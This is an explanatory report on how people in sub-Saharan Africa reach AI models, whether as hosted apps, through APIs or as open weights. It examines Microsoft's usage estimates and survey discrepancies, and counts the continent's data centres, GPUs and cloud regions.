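# Access to AI in sub-Saharan Africa: frontier models, computing power and open-weight systems

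## What access to an AI model means and how models reach African users

People, firms and governments in sub-Saharan Africa mostly use AI that companies on other continents build and run. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the leading publicly listed AI companies are mostly headquartered in the United States and China. A nurse in Kenya, a software firm in Lagos, a ministry in Kigali and an armed group in the Sahel can all use some of what those companies make, but they get access in different ways. How they get access determines what they need, who can monitor their use, and whether anyone can cut them off.

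### Weights, training and inference

An AI model is stored as computer files containing numbers called weights, which determine how software turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model.

In training, a developer sets a model's weights by feeding it enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjusting the numbers until its outputs improve. This takes compute, meaning specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the power and cooling they need. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

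Inference is running a trained model to get answers. A single answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute that training does, so a country that cannot train a frontier model can still use one. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. For example, a developer who wants a model to handle health questions in Swahili might fine-tune it on many thousands of such questions with approved answers. Quantisation is storing a model's weights with fewer bits, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware at some loss of quality.

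With a closed model, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and outsiders can at most send inputs and receive outputs. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses this distinction but acknowledges that it is a simplification. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider range, from models that no outsider can use to releases of weights, training data and code together. A model can also be open-weight without being open source. Meta, for instance, publishes the weights of its Llama models but not the training code, and its licence restricts what users may do.

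People can use an open-weight model without holding its weights. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, publishes model weights and also runs a chat app. Someone using the app is using DeepSeek's computers, and depends on DeepSeek as much as a ChatGPT user depends on OpenAI. Using a model on a provider's machines is hosted access, whether or not the provider has published the weights.

### Five routes to one clinic

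Suppose a clinic in an East African district town wants a Swahili-speaking AI assistant to answer patients' questions between visits and help nurses with their notes. It has five ways to get one.

| Route | What the user needs | Who can see the use | Who can refuse it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app, free or paid | A phone, an internet connection, usually an account | The app's provider | The provider; the owner of the messaging app, if the chatbot sits inside one | The provider or the messaging app's owner |
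| API (a paid connection from the user's software to a hosted model) | A programmer, a connection, a payment method that the provider accepts | The model's provider | The provider | The provider |
| Product from a local firm or charity | Sometimes only a basic phone | The local operator; also the model's provider, if the product uses an API | The local operator or any company it relies on | The local operator or any company it relies on |
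| Open weights on rented GPUs | An engineer, a cloud account, money for machine time | The user; the cloud company sees the account and the machine time | The cloud company | The cloud company can close the account, but the user can keep the weights |
| Open weights on the user's own machine | Suitable hardware, electricity, technical skill, one download | The user | A download site can remove its copy | Nobody at a distance |

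The quickest way for a nurse to get access is to install a chat app. Providers have been cutting the price of these apps. In October 2025 OpenAI brought a cheap subscription, ChatGPT Go, to Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. TechCabal's *OpenAI brings ChatGPT's cheapest plan to Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa* (2025) gives the price as ₦7,000 ($4.71). Google is offering eligible university and college students across Africa a free year of its AI Plus plan (Okosi, 2026, *One year of Gemini, on us for students*).

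Network and payment companies also bundle AI. Google's *Partnering with Cassava Technologies to bring Gemini to millions across Africa* describes a scheme that lets eligible users open the Gemini app without spending mobile data. In Ethiopia, the mobile-money service M-PESA sells a bundle of AI tools from the African firm Gebeya, which subscribers pay for from their M-PESA wallets (Wolfenden, 2026, *Gebeya and M-PESA Ethiopia Partner to Bring AI-Powered Creation Tools*). The mobile operator MTN and Microsoft planned something similar for selected markets from early 2026 (Onyeagoro, 2025, *MTN Marks 300 Million Customers with New AI Collaboration with Microsoft*).

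None of these offers helps a patient who is not online. According to *The Mobile Economy Africa 2026* (2026), the annual survey by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, 63% of Africa's population lives within mobile broadband coverage but does not use it. Whatever a nurse at the clinic types about a patient goes to the provider's servers. The provider can also refuse customers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* states that accounts used from an unsupported country may be blocked or suspended, and that OpenAI blocks users whose payment methods come from outside its list of supported countries.

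A chatbot inside a messaging app also depends on the app's owner. ChatGPT left WhatsApp on 15 January 2026 because Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had banned general-purpose AI chatbots from the platform, as Digital Watch's *ChatGPT to exit WhatsApp after Meta policy change* reported. It remained available as an app and on the web. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) permits other companies' general-purpose assistants only where the law requires Meta to allow them. The October 2026 version lists Brazil, Türkiye, Italy and 29 other European countries, but no country in sub-Saharan Africa. A clinic's own health line on WhatsApp seems to fall outside the ban, but Meta decides what the ban covers and can change it.

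An API gives the clinic more control over what the assistant does. A programmer can write standing instructions and attach the clinic's leaflets and opening hours to every question sent to the model. Some providers also sell fine-tuning through the API, but the adapted model stays on the provider's machines. Access is restricted in much the same way as for the chat app. OpenAI publishes a list of countries where its API works and treats all others as unsupported.

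Few district clinics employ a programmer, so they are more likely to sign up for a service that a local organisation has built. One example is PROMPTS, from the Kenyan charity Jacaranda Health, which answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers by text message, so they need no internet connection. According to a case study by Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), the charity took Meta's open-weight model Llama 3, trained it in Swahili and then trained it on more than a million health questions and answers. PROMPTS receives 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day. The model can answer about 70% of them and passes urgent ones to nurses, who telephone the mother. These figures come from a vendor describing its customer, as PROMPTS runs on computers rented from AWS.

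The operator of such a product sees what its users write. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) describes a support worker in Jacaranda's Nairobi office reading hundreds of messages a day in English and Kiswahili, many of them intimate. This reduces users' privacy, but it also allows someone to notice when a woman with a severe headache and blurred vision needs to go to a hospital.

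The clinic could instead run an open-weight model itself or, more plausibly, a district health office could run one for several clinics. Either would depend on a cloud company, often a foreign one, if it rented GPUs. Vota (2026), in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor*, notes that even the African firm Lelapa AI, which trained its own small language model, rents GPUs overseas and works during Silicon Valley's night to get time on them. If a cloud company closed an account, a user who had kept a copy of the weights could still run the model with another supplier.

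A clinic that runs a model on its own hardware depends on nobody for day-to-day use. Jacaranda Health designed its Swahili model, UlizaLlama, for organisations to host on their own servers, so that sensitive information stays with them. Depending on its size, a model can need anything from a phone to a rack of expensive GPUs. But no provider monitors the model for failures or repairs it, so if it starts recommending a wrong dose, the clinic has to notice the error itself.

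### Access that someone can take back

All hosted access is revocable. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that keeps a model on its own machines can monitor use, limit its rate, detect odd activity, investigate abuse, revoke access, discontinue the model and update safeguards, which are measures that make a model or its provider refuse or detect harmful use. The developer loses all these powers over a copy that somebody else has downloaded.

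A government can also force a company to revoke access. According to a Brookings essay, African AI safety researchers depend on the will of the firms that share models and of the countries where those firms are based. Vota calls hosted access "a subscription with a kill switch". For example, a US Commerce Department order took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide in June 2026. Vota advises building public services on small models that run on local devices, because no directive from abroad can switch those off.

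He acknowledges that the chips, base models and security patches still come from elsewhere. Downloading a model replaces the risk of losing a tool already in use with the risk of missing the next one. The second risk depends partly on the open-weight lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and appearing in a model that anyone can download. This looks like a good trade for a clinic, whose patients will ask much the same questions next year, but a team defending a bank against hackers may find last year's model inadequate. The supply of new open-weight models is also uncertain. The Brookings essay points out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral both moved away from openness after initially favouring it.

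Anyone who downloads a model can keep it permanently, and the argument over open weights begins with this fact. Bengio and colleagues explain that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual misusers, but that determined people can still find a copy or keep the one they have. Those people can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and the developer cannot make them install a corrected version. Nobody in Washington can therefore switch off the clinic's assistant or a fraudster's copy of the same model. Whether that matters in a given case depends on the marginal risk of the release, meaning the harm it adds to what was already possible.

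### Three groups of users

States, meaning ministries, regulators and armed forces, are one group. They can negotiate directly with a provider, buy machines on a scale that no clinic can, and write the rules that everyone else in the country must follow. Lawful non-state users are the largest group and include private persons, firms, universities and charities. They generally accept the provider's existing terms. Unlawful users, meaning armed groups and criminals, are unwelcome on any hosted service, but a chat app cannot identify the person using it, so they have the same access as lawful private users until something in their use reveals them.

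For this last group, a hosted app is easy to use and often very capable, but it leaves records with a company that can close the account. Downloaded weights leave no such records but demand more skill. Bengio and colleagues judge that many people will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and are concerned about the few who are highly motivated.

All three groups use the same routes, so a restriction aimed at one tends to affect the others. For example, a provider that blocks a whole country to keep out fraudsters also cuts off the clinics there.

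### Why access is not yet capability

A nurse with a chat app has access to a model, but that access may not improve what the clinic can do. In its 2026 report, the World Bank describes three steps for countries: adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local conditions and, over time, advance the technology by building frontier models and the infrastructure behind them. Each step takes more money, skill and infrastructure than the one before.

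Adopting an AI tool is often not enough to get good results. A medical AI tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on data from rich countries where doctors order more of them. A British model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients performed much worse on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. A tool that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. Results also vary between users. When small businesses in Kenya got an AI adviser over WhatsApp, only those already doing well benefited, because they were better at choosing which advice to follow.

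The Bank therefore expects the largest gains from adaptation. For the clinic, this might mean fine-tuning a model on local questions, basing its answers on the national treatment guidelines, and having Swahili-speaking nurses check those answers before any patient sees them. Open weights allow the deepest changes, and the Bank names several open models that local developers can build on, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. But much adaptation does not require access to the weights. A developer can connect a hosted model to local documents, or offer it over a voice line for people who cannot read.

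Advancing the frontier is out of reach for nearly everyone. Five American companies together expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which exceeds the yearly output of many countries. The Bank uses "advancing" a little loosely, since its example is Lelapa AI's InkubaLM. That model was trained from scratch in five African languages, but it has only 400 million weights and is nowhere near the frontier. An African firm today can realistically train a small model of its own, but not compete at the frontier.

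Access to AI also differs from capability for unlawful users. How much a chatbot on a phone helps an armed group depends on the group's people, money and materials, and on what it could already have learned from a search engine or a manual. Researchers call the improvement that AI brings over an actor's other means "uplift", which download counts cannot measure.

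## Usage data and surveys: how many people and firms use AI, and which models

The most widely quoted figures on AI use in Africa come from Microsoft. The company estimates AI user share in 147 economies, meaning the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. In the second quarter of 2026, the share was 18.8% worldwide, 28.8% in the Global North (broadly, the rich countries) and 16.2% in the Global South, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026).

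Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) includes a full table of AI use in individual African countries for the first quarter of 2026. South Africa has the highest share on the continent at 23.1%, while Nigeria has 10.1% and Kenya 8.7%. The Nigerian figure is an average that Nigeria shares with eleven other countries. The Kenyan figure is far below the result of a survey reported in August 2026, in which 97.5% of online adults in Kenya had used AI in the past month. The reliability of all three figures depends on how Microsoft produces them.

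### From Windows computers to a whole population

Microsoft's figures start from telemetry, the usage records that Windows computers send to the company unless their users opt out. The records show visits to 19 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Microsoft's own Copilot. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, the technical paper behind the figures, Misra, Wang and colleagues exclude anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity of any kind in a month. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that a single visit to one of the 19 tools is enough to count someone as an AI user. A student who opens ChatGPT once in three months therefore counts the same as a programmer who has it open all day.

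In some countries, few people opt in to sharing their data with Microsoft. Where the opt-in rate is below the global average, Misra and colleagues blend the country's own figure with the global figure. If a country's opt-in rate is half the global average, the two figures are weighted equally.

The result describes people who use Windows computers, and many Africans have no computer at all. So the researchers estimate how many computers and tablets a country has, by dividing the number of active Windows devices by Windows' share of the market, and then divide by the working-age population. They rescale this ratio into a score:

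device score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) ÷ (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio)

Each country gets a score based on its number of devices per person. The country with the fewest scores 0.1, and a country at the 90th percentile scores 1. Multiplying this score by the share of Windows users who visit AI tools gives an estimate of the share of the population that uses AI on a computer.

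Misra and colleagues account for phone users last. They take the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in each country and assume that AI use splits between phones and computers in the same proportion. If a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times its region's average, they use the regional average instead. They then add the phone users to the computer users and subtract an estimate of the number of people who use both.

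For example, suppose that 30% of Windows users in a hypothetical country visit an AI tool, the country's device score is 0.12, and phones carry 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers. The computer share is 30% × 0.12, or 3.6%, and the phone share is 3.6% × 1.5, or 5.4%. Multiplying the two shares gives an overlap of about 0.2%. Subtracting this from their sum gives an AI user share of 8.8%.

Most of this country's device score comes from the constant of 0.1 that Misra and colleagues add to every country's score, because countries with very few computers would otherwise get unrealistically low estimates. The adjustment is sensible, but the researchers chose the size of the constant, and it strongly affects the estimates for the poorest countries. With a device score of 0.02, this country's estimated AI user share would be only 1.5%.

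The assumption about phones is harder to judge. Microsoft observes AI use mainly on Windows desktops and tablets, so it has to extrapolate from computer owners to people who have only an Android phone. Computer owners are probably richer and more likely to work in offices, which could make them heavier users of AI. But people with only a phone may also use it for schoolwork and letters that others would do on a laptop. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about phones are difficult to validate.

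Microsoft's quarterly reports also list internet penetration among the adjustments. The formula in the technical paper has no separate term for it, so a lack of internet access lowers the estimate only indirectly, mostly through the shortage of devices. The method uses population figures to convert the count of devices into devices per person and the final share into a number of users.

The measure also leaves out much of the AI that the clinic in the previous section might use. A pregnant woman who texts a question to PROMPTS gets an answer from a language model, but she isn't counted because she hasn't visited any of the 19 tools. Nor is a customer of a Lagos firm whose software calls a model through an API. Some newer chatbots are missing too. According to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, a Finnish news report on the second-quarter figures, Microsoft acknowledges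 this and plans to widen the measure in its next report, a change it expects to raise China's figure in particular.

### Twelve measured countries and four averages

Microsoft's table covers 41 economies in sub-Saharan Africa, but only 12 have their own estimate. The other 29 have too little telemetry, so Microsoft pools each with its neighbours and gives every economy in the group the same number. It does this for only seven economies in the rest of the world.

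| Country or group | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Share of internet users, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 19.3% | 23.1% | 25% |
| Namibia | 13.0% | 15.1% | 20% |
| Gabon | 12.3% | 15.0% | 17% |
| Botswana | 12.8% | 14.8% | 16% |
| Senegal | 12.4% | 13.9% | 20% |
| Zambia | 11.7% | 13.1% | 34% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 10.8% | 13.1% | 26% |
| Gambia | 10.6% | 11.4% | 23% |
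| Lesotho | 8.8% | 9.8% | 18% |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.7% | 22% |
| Zimbabwe | 6.9% | 8.5% | 18% |
| Rwanda | 6.0% | 7.2% | 17% |
| *Average for Angola, Madagascar, Malawi and Mozambique* | 8.9% | 10.9% | |
| *Average for Nigeria, Ghana and ten other West African countries* | 8.7% | 10.1% | |
| *Average for Cameroon, both Congos, Chad and the Central African Republic* | 7.0% | 8.7% | |
| *Average for Ethiopia, Tanzania, Uganda and five other countries in and around East Africa* | 6.4% | 7.6% | |

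The region's three most populous countries, Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, are all among the 29 without an estimate. Misra and colleagues include only countries with at least two million people and enough monthly traffic for a robust estimate. Nigeria has over a hundred times that population, so it must have had too little traffic. This suggests that few Nigerians use Windows computers that send usage data to Microsoft, but it reveals little about how many use ChatGPT on a phone.

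These averages are often mistaken for national measurements. iAfrica, for example, lists Nigeria at 10.1% and Kenya "at just 8.7%", but the data do not show that Nigerians use AI more than Kenyans do. Niger and Mali have the same 10.1% as Nigeria, and in early 2026 the figure rose by 0.8 points in all twelve countries in the West African group. Nigeria is by far the largest of these countries and may well dominate the pooled data, in which case 10.1% would describe Nigeria better than Niger, but Microsoft does not publish the weights.

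Calculations that use the regional averages can produce odd results. Misra and colleagues estimate how common AI is among internet users by dividing each country's AI user share by the share of its people who are online. For Uganda, this divides a regional average by a low national figure for internet use. The result is 66%, which would be the highest rate of AI use among internet users in the world, above Singapore's 61%. Burundi comes out at 55% and Chad at 51% for the same reason.

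Calculating AI use as a share of internet users makes more sense for the 12 measured countries. In the first half of 2025, the share of South Africa's population using AI was about two and a half times Kenya's, but among internet users the shares were 25% in South Africa and 22% in Kenya. Zambia's was higher than both, at 34%. Misra and colleagues made the same comparison for the 15 economies with the lowest internet use among those that had their own estimates. They found that 23% of internet users there used AI, compared with 20% elsewhere. They conclude that the main obstacle in these countries is access, and that people who get online want AI as much as anyone.

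The finding that connected Africans use AI at something like the world rate is plausible, but there are two reasons to discount it somewhat. The first people to get online in a poor country tend to be educated and well-off, so the next ten million may be less interested in a chatbot or less able to use one, as Misra and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the result may also come from the method. The constant of 0.1 raises the estimate in countries with few computers, and the researchers then divide by a small internet share, which magnifies the increase.

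Outside checks on the figures are weak for Africa. Misra and colleagues compared their estimates with Google searches for ChatGPT and named Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama as countries with exceptionally high search interest, but none of these is in Africa. Sri Lanka's high search interest also doesn't match their estimate of its AI user share, which is low at 6%, or 12% of internet users. An older World Bank ranking by ChatGPT visits per internet user had Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis at the top, probably because a few heavy users can distort the figures for a small country.

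Microsoft's figures are more useful for tracking change over time, since a constant error in the level matters less for that purpose. The gap between North and South widened from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft attributes low use in the South to gaps in electricity, connectivity and digital skills. It says adoption is growing more than twice as fast in the North, which is true in percentage points. Relative to starting levels, however, adoption grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South over the period, so the South is growing at nearly the same rate from a lower base but not catching up. Kenya's share grew more slowly than the world's, rising by about a ninth between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, compared with more than a sixth worldwide.

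### DeepSeek's share of African use

Microsoft has also estimated the market share of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. A map in its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts DeepSeek's share in late 2025 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia. The map gives only ranges for African countries, with Ethiopia and Zimbabwe at 16% to 20%. Microsoft estimates that use of DeepSeek is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions.

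If DeepSeek's market share of about a fifth means its share of AI users, then between 1.2% and 1.5% of working-age Zimbabweans used it in the second half of 2025. The estimate for Ethiopia is similar, though it is based on the East African average. ChatGPT and other rivals had most of the market in both countries.

Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's popularity to price and distribution. The chatbot is free, so users don't need a subscription or a credit card. Huawei, which supplies much of Africa's telecommunications equipment, and other Chinese companies also promoted it through partnerships, outreach and integration with telecom services. Price alone cannot explain much, because ChatGPT has a free version too, but DeepSeek had an advantage because it gave away its best model while OpenAI kept more of its best for paying users. That advantage may have shrunk since OpenAI and Google began their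 cheap and free offers in Africa. Promotion by phone companies could have a more lasting effect, but Microsoft does not estimate how many users DeepSeek gained that way.

Microsoft competes with DeepSeek. Its Copilot is on the same list of 19 tools, and its report describes DeepSeek's spread as a way for China to extend its influence. An American company that sells to governments may gain from alarm about Chinese AI, but it also has an obvious reason not to advertise a rival. Nobody outside Microsoft can recalculate the figures, because the telemetry is proprietary. If DeepSeek reached Africans mainly through phones and telecom operators, visits from Windows computers are also a poor guide to its share and could easily understate it.

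It is also unclear whether DeepSeek brought new people to AI in Africa. It did in China, where Misra and colleagues found that AI user share rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released its new model in January 2025, while the American share stayed at around 25%. Microsoft's published figures for African countries begin with the first half of 2025, after the launch, so they cannot show whether Zimbabwe's DeepSeek users were new to chatbots or had switched from ChatGPT.

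Microsoft's map of DeepSeek's market share can only reflect visits to a hosted chatbot, whose users depend on DeepSeek whether or not the model's weights are public. A software firm in Nairobi that downloads the weights and runs them on a rented GPU does not appear in the figures. DeepSeek's share is nevertheless often taken as evidence that Africans are adopting open-weight models, and Microsoft encourages this reading by treating the free chatbot and the free weights as a single offer.

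The open licence may still have helped the app indirectly. It allows a telecom operator or cloud company to host the model and build it into its own products without asking DeepSeek for permission. It also earned DeepSeek much goodwill among developers. In its report on the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft credits open-weight models with lowering costs and making local adaptation easier, according to Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*. These benefits go to people who build with the weights, and counts of chatbot visits don't measure how many of them there are in Africa.

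### What people use AI for, and what firm surveys count

AI user share does not measure what people use AI for. Microsoft's analysis of Copilot conversations in the second quarter of 2026 gives a rough idea. Blu Radio reports that homework questions made up a 32% larger share of conversations in the Global South than worldwide, and learning new skills a 29% larger share. If homework made up 10% of conversations worldwide, for example, it would make up about 13% in the South. In the North, people leaned towards researching things to buy and asking for advice.

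Microsoft suggests that younger populations are part of the reason, and sub-Saharan Africa's population is among the youngest in the world. However, the Global South here includes India and Latin America, which have far more internet users than sub-Saharan Africa, and people who choose Copilot may differ from people who choose ChatGPT. The result makes it likely that studying is a common use of AI in African countries, but it does not show how common.

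Misra and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 78% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business. In such a survey, a company with 500 employees counts as a user if its marketing team writes advertisements with a chatbot, so the share of firms using AI can be high even when the share of workers using it is low. The gap can be even wider in sub-Saharan Africa, where most people work outside formal firms. A market trader who asks ChatGPT how to price her stock counts as an AI user but isn't included in any survey of registered companies.

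Data on firms in poor countries have also been scarce. Misra and colleagues quote Khan and colleagues, who concluded in 2024 that they could not study AI in low-income countries quantitatively, because nobody had collected national figures on its use.

### The Kenyan discrepancy

Usage data and surveys differ most visibly on Kenya. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) reports a survey by the firm GWI in which 97.5% of online adults in Kenya had used at least one AI tool in the past month, the highest share of any country GWI covers. Reframed's *South Africa's AI adoption is outpacing the continent* sets this beside Microsoft's figure of 8.7% for the country, the lowest of the large African economies that the outlet compares, and explains that the two sources count different things.

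The most obvious difference is that GWI's figure covers only people who are online, while Microsoft's covers everyone aged 15 to 64. The tables in Misra and colleagues' paper equate 7.8% of Kenya's working-age population with 21.7% of its connected population, which implies that about 36% of Kenyans use the internet. If 97.5% of those internet users use AI, then about 35% of the population does. This removes most of the gap in percentage points, but the survey still implies four times as many users as Microsoft estimates.

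The true gap could be larger. The 36% covers people of all ages, and small children rarely go online, so the share of adults who are online is probably higher. If 50% of adults were online, the survey would imply that 49% of all adults use AI, more than five times Microsoft's figure.

The difference in time periods cannot explain the remaining gap, because it should make Microsoft's figure higher than GWI's. GWI asked about the past month, whereas Microsoft counted anyone who visited a tool even once in a quarter.

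A broader definition of AI probably explains some of the fourfold gap between GWI's and Microsoft's figures for Kenya. "At least one AI tool" could include a translation app or a search engine's summary, depending on how the respondent understands the question, while Microsoft counts only its 19 tools. The global figures suggest that the gap is large everywhere. GWI's global figure is 81.2% of online adults. About two-thirds of the world's people are online, so this corresponds to roughly 54% of the population, three times Microsoft's 17.8%. Most of the gap in Kenya therefore reflects a general disagreement between the two sources, rather than anything specific to Kenya.

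The United Arab Emirates complicates this explanation. Microsoft's estimate of AI use there was 70.1% in the first quarter of 2026, and GWI's survey figure is below Kenya's 97.5%. Because practically everyone in the country is online, GWI's figure can be at most 1.4 times Microsoft's. If a loose definition of AI explained the whole gap between the two sources, they should differ by more than that in the Emirates too, although a loose definition can add fewer people where most already use chatbots.

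Nearly everyone who wants a computer has one in the Emirates, but not in Kenya. This difference points to phones as a possible source of error in Microsoft's estimate for Kenya. Microsoft extrapolates from the minority with Windows computers, so it can miss AI use that is peculiar to phones. For instance, a Kenyan who talks to Meta's assistant inside WhatsApp does not visit an AI site on a computer and may generate little of the ordinary web traffic that Microsoft uses to estimate phone use.

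It also points to who answers the surveys, which companies such as GWI usually conduct online. An online sample can resemble the whole population in the Emirates, but in Kenya it is likely to draw on people in towns with good internet connections and time to fill in questionnaires, who are also the most likely to use a chatbot. Some may also exaggerate, since AI is fashionable and claiming to use it is easy. A result of 97.5% would mean that almost every online adult in Kenya had used AI in the past month, which is hard to believe of a country where many people use the internet mainly for messages and mobile money.

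Both problems are worst where computers and connections are scarce, so comparing countries cannot separate them. An in-person survey of a random sample of Kenyan households, with questions about named chatbots, could. On present evidence, the share of working-age Kenyans who use AI is probably above Microsoft's 8.7%, because its method is weakest for people who have only a phone. The share is probably also well below 35%, which would require nearly every Kenyan on the internet to use AI. A figure between the two, such as 18%, would be about twice Microsoft's estimate and put Kenya level with the world average instead of near the bottom of the table.

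## Counts of chips, power, connections and prices

Africa has about 18% of the world's people but roughly 1% of its data-centre capacity, which is the power that data centres can supply to their computers. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) puts the share below 1% and *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) below 2%, while Semafor's *Nvidia invests in pan-African tech firm Cassava* cites a figure of around 1% from the research firm Xalam Analytics. Much of this capacity runs ordinary services such as banking and web hosting, so total capacity is only a rough guide to how much AI the continent can run.

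Africa looks better supplied when measured by its number of data centres. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) cites an industry listing of 256 data centres in Africa, almost half the United Kingdom's 540. But a data centre can be anything from a few rooms of servers to a campus that draws as much power as a city. The paper also cites a count of just over 140 for Africa, so the sources evidently disagree about what qualifies. South Africa has 64 data centres, Nigeria 28 and Kenya 19.

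### Supercomputers and cloud regions

The number of GPUs would be more informative, but it is hard to establish. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* gives a figure of roughly 15,000 for the whole continent. The machines that researchers can identify contain far fewer in total. In *Take the Train*, Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2025) introduced the Africa Compute Tracker, an online map built from manufacturers' reports, academic papers, government records and partnership announcements. It covers machines faster than 0.2 petaFLOPS, or 200 trillion calculations a second, and anyone can report a missing one through a public form.

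Africa has up to 35 supercomputers in 11 countries, but most of its computing capacity comes from ordinary processors used for scientific work such as weather forecasting. Manouan and colleagues list five notable installations and compare them with a single AI machine that Nvidia, the dominant maker of GPUs, launched in 2024.

| Machine | GPUs | Rated speed (petaFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Tunisia, DGX A100 (2020) | 8 A100s | 5.0 |
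| Morocco, Toubkal (2020) | None at first; about 32 added in 2022 and 2025 | 3.15 before the upgrades |
| South Africa, Lengau (2016) | 36 V100s | 1.03 |
| Senegal, Taouey (2019) | 48 V100s | 0.54 |
| Côte d'Ivoire, unnamed (2018) | 24 K80s | 0.32 |
| *For comparison: one Nvidia DGX B200 (2024)* | 8 B200s | 72 to 144 |

The five machines have about 150 GPUs in total, about 1% of the estimated 15,000. The rest would have to be in company data centres, laboratories and offices, unless the estimate includes chips announced but not installed.

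The speeds in the table exaggerate the gap somewhat, because Nvidia rates its AI machines on low-precision arithmetic, which is much faster and good enough for AI, while operators usually rate scientific supercomputers on high-precision arithmetic. The Ivorian figure also looks doubtful. Manouan and colleagues credit each of the 24 K80s with up to 5.6 teraFLOPS, or 0.13 petaFLOPS in total, which is below the tracker's threshold. But the gap is real, and age makes it worse, because old GPUs are slow at some of the techniques that make language models efficient, or can't run them at all.

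A rated speed also does not measure how busy a machine is. A supercomputer that stands idle for half the year because of power cuts or a lack of trained staff looks the same on the map as an equally fast one with a queue of users.

Most developers who need a GPU rent one from a cloud company. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, maps where they can do so. In October 2023 the researchers used the websites and customer interfaces of six large providers, three American and three Chinese, to list their cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres in one area. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 regions, in 30 countries, offered GPUs. South Africa was the only African country with a cloud region. It had three, but only one offered GPUs, and its best was the V100, a model from 2017.

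Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", countries with chips better suited to inference the "Compute South", and countries with no public cloud GPUs the "Compute Desert". In this classification, South Africa belongs to the Compute South and the rest of the continent to the Compute Desert.

A newer census from the same Oxford research covers nine providers. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, it found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, and South Africa was again the only African country among them.

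Both censuses count cloud regions rather than chips, because the cloud companies don't disclose how many GPUs each region has. They also leave out smaller local providers, so Nigeria would still be classed as a "compute desert" if an African company opened a large GPU site in Lagos.

The word "desert" describes only the hardware within a country's borders. A developer in Accra can still rent a GPU in Frankfurt. Lelapa AI rents GPUs overseas, and Jacaranda Health rents them from AWS. Inventories of African hardware don't include those chips. The distance adds little delay. Manouan and colleagues cite measurements of 74 to 84 milliseconds for a signal to travel from Africa to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud region and back, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. A person reading a chatbot's answer probably wouldn't notice the difference, though it adds to the delay in a spoken conversation.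 The legal consequences are larger. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a state can enforce its rules most easily on machines within its borders, and most African states have no such machines.

### Where the 5% figure comes from

Only 5% of Africa's AI talent has the computing power it needs, according to a much-repeated statistic from a guest post on the website of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). The post, *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), drew on an analysis of 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, a platform that hosts AI competitions. About 1% had GPUs in their own offices, and another 4% paid for GPUs in the cloud, typically with credits or venture capital. The other 95% used laptops without GPUs or Google Colab, which offers limited free GPU time.

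The analysis measured which hardware people used, not whether it was enough for them. Many people on a competition platform are students or beginners, who can learn a great deal on Colab, so free GPU time may be adequate for them. But Tsado and Lee consider most of the 4% badly served, because they could afford only about $1,000 a month. The 5% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people have adequate compute, however one defines "adequate".

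Later publications omit these details. The World Economic Forum writes that 5% of "AI innovators" have reliable access to advanced compute. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure for all of Africa's AI talent and credits it to the UNDP. The UNDP's website carried the post, but its authors run Zindi and Alliance4ai, an organisation that promotes AI in Africa, and they were arguing for a $15 million investment in GPUs on the continent. This is a reason to consult their original numbers, though not to reject them.

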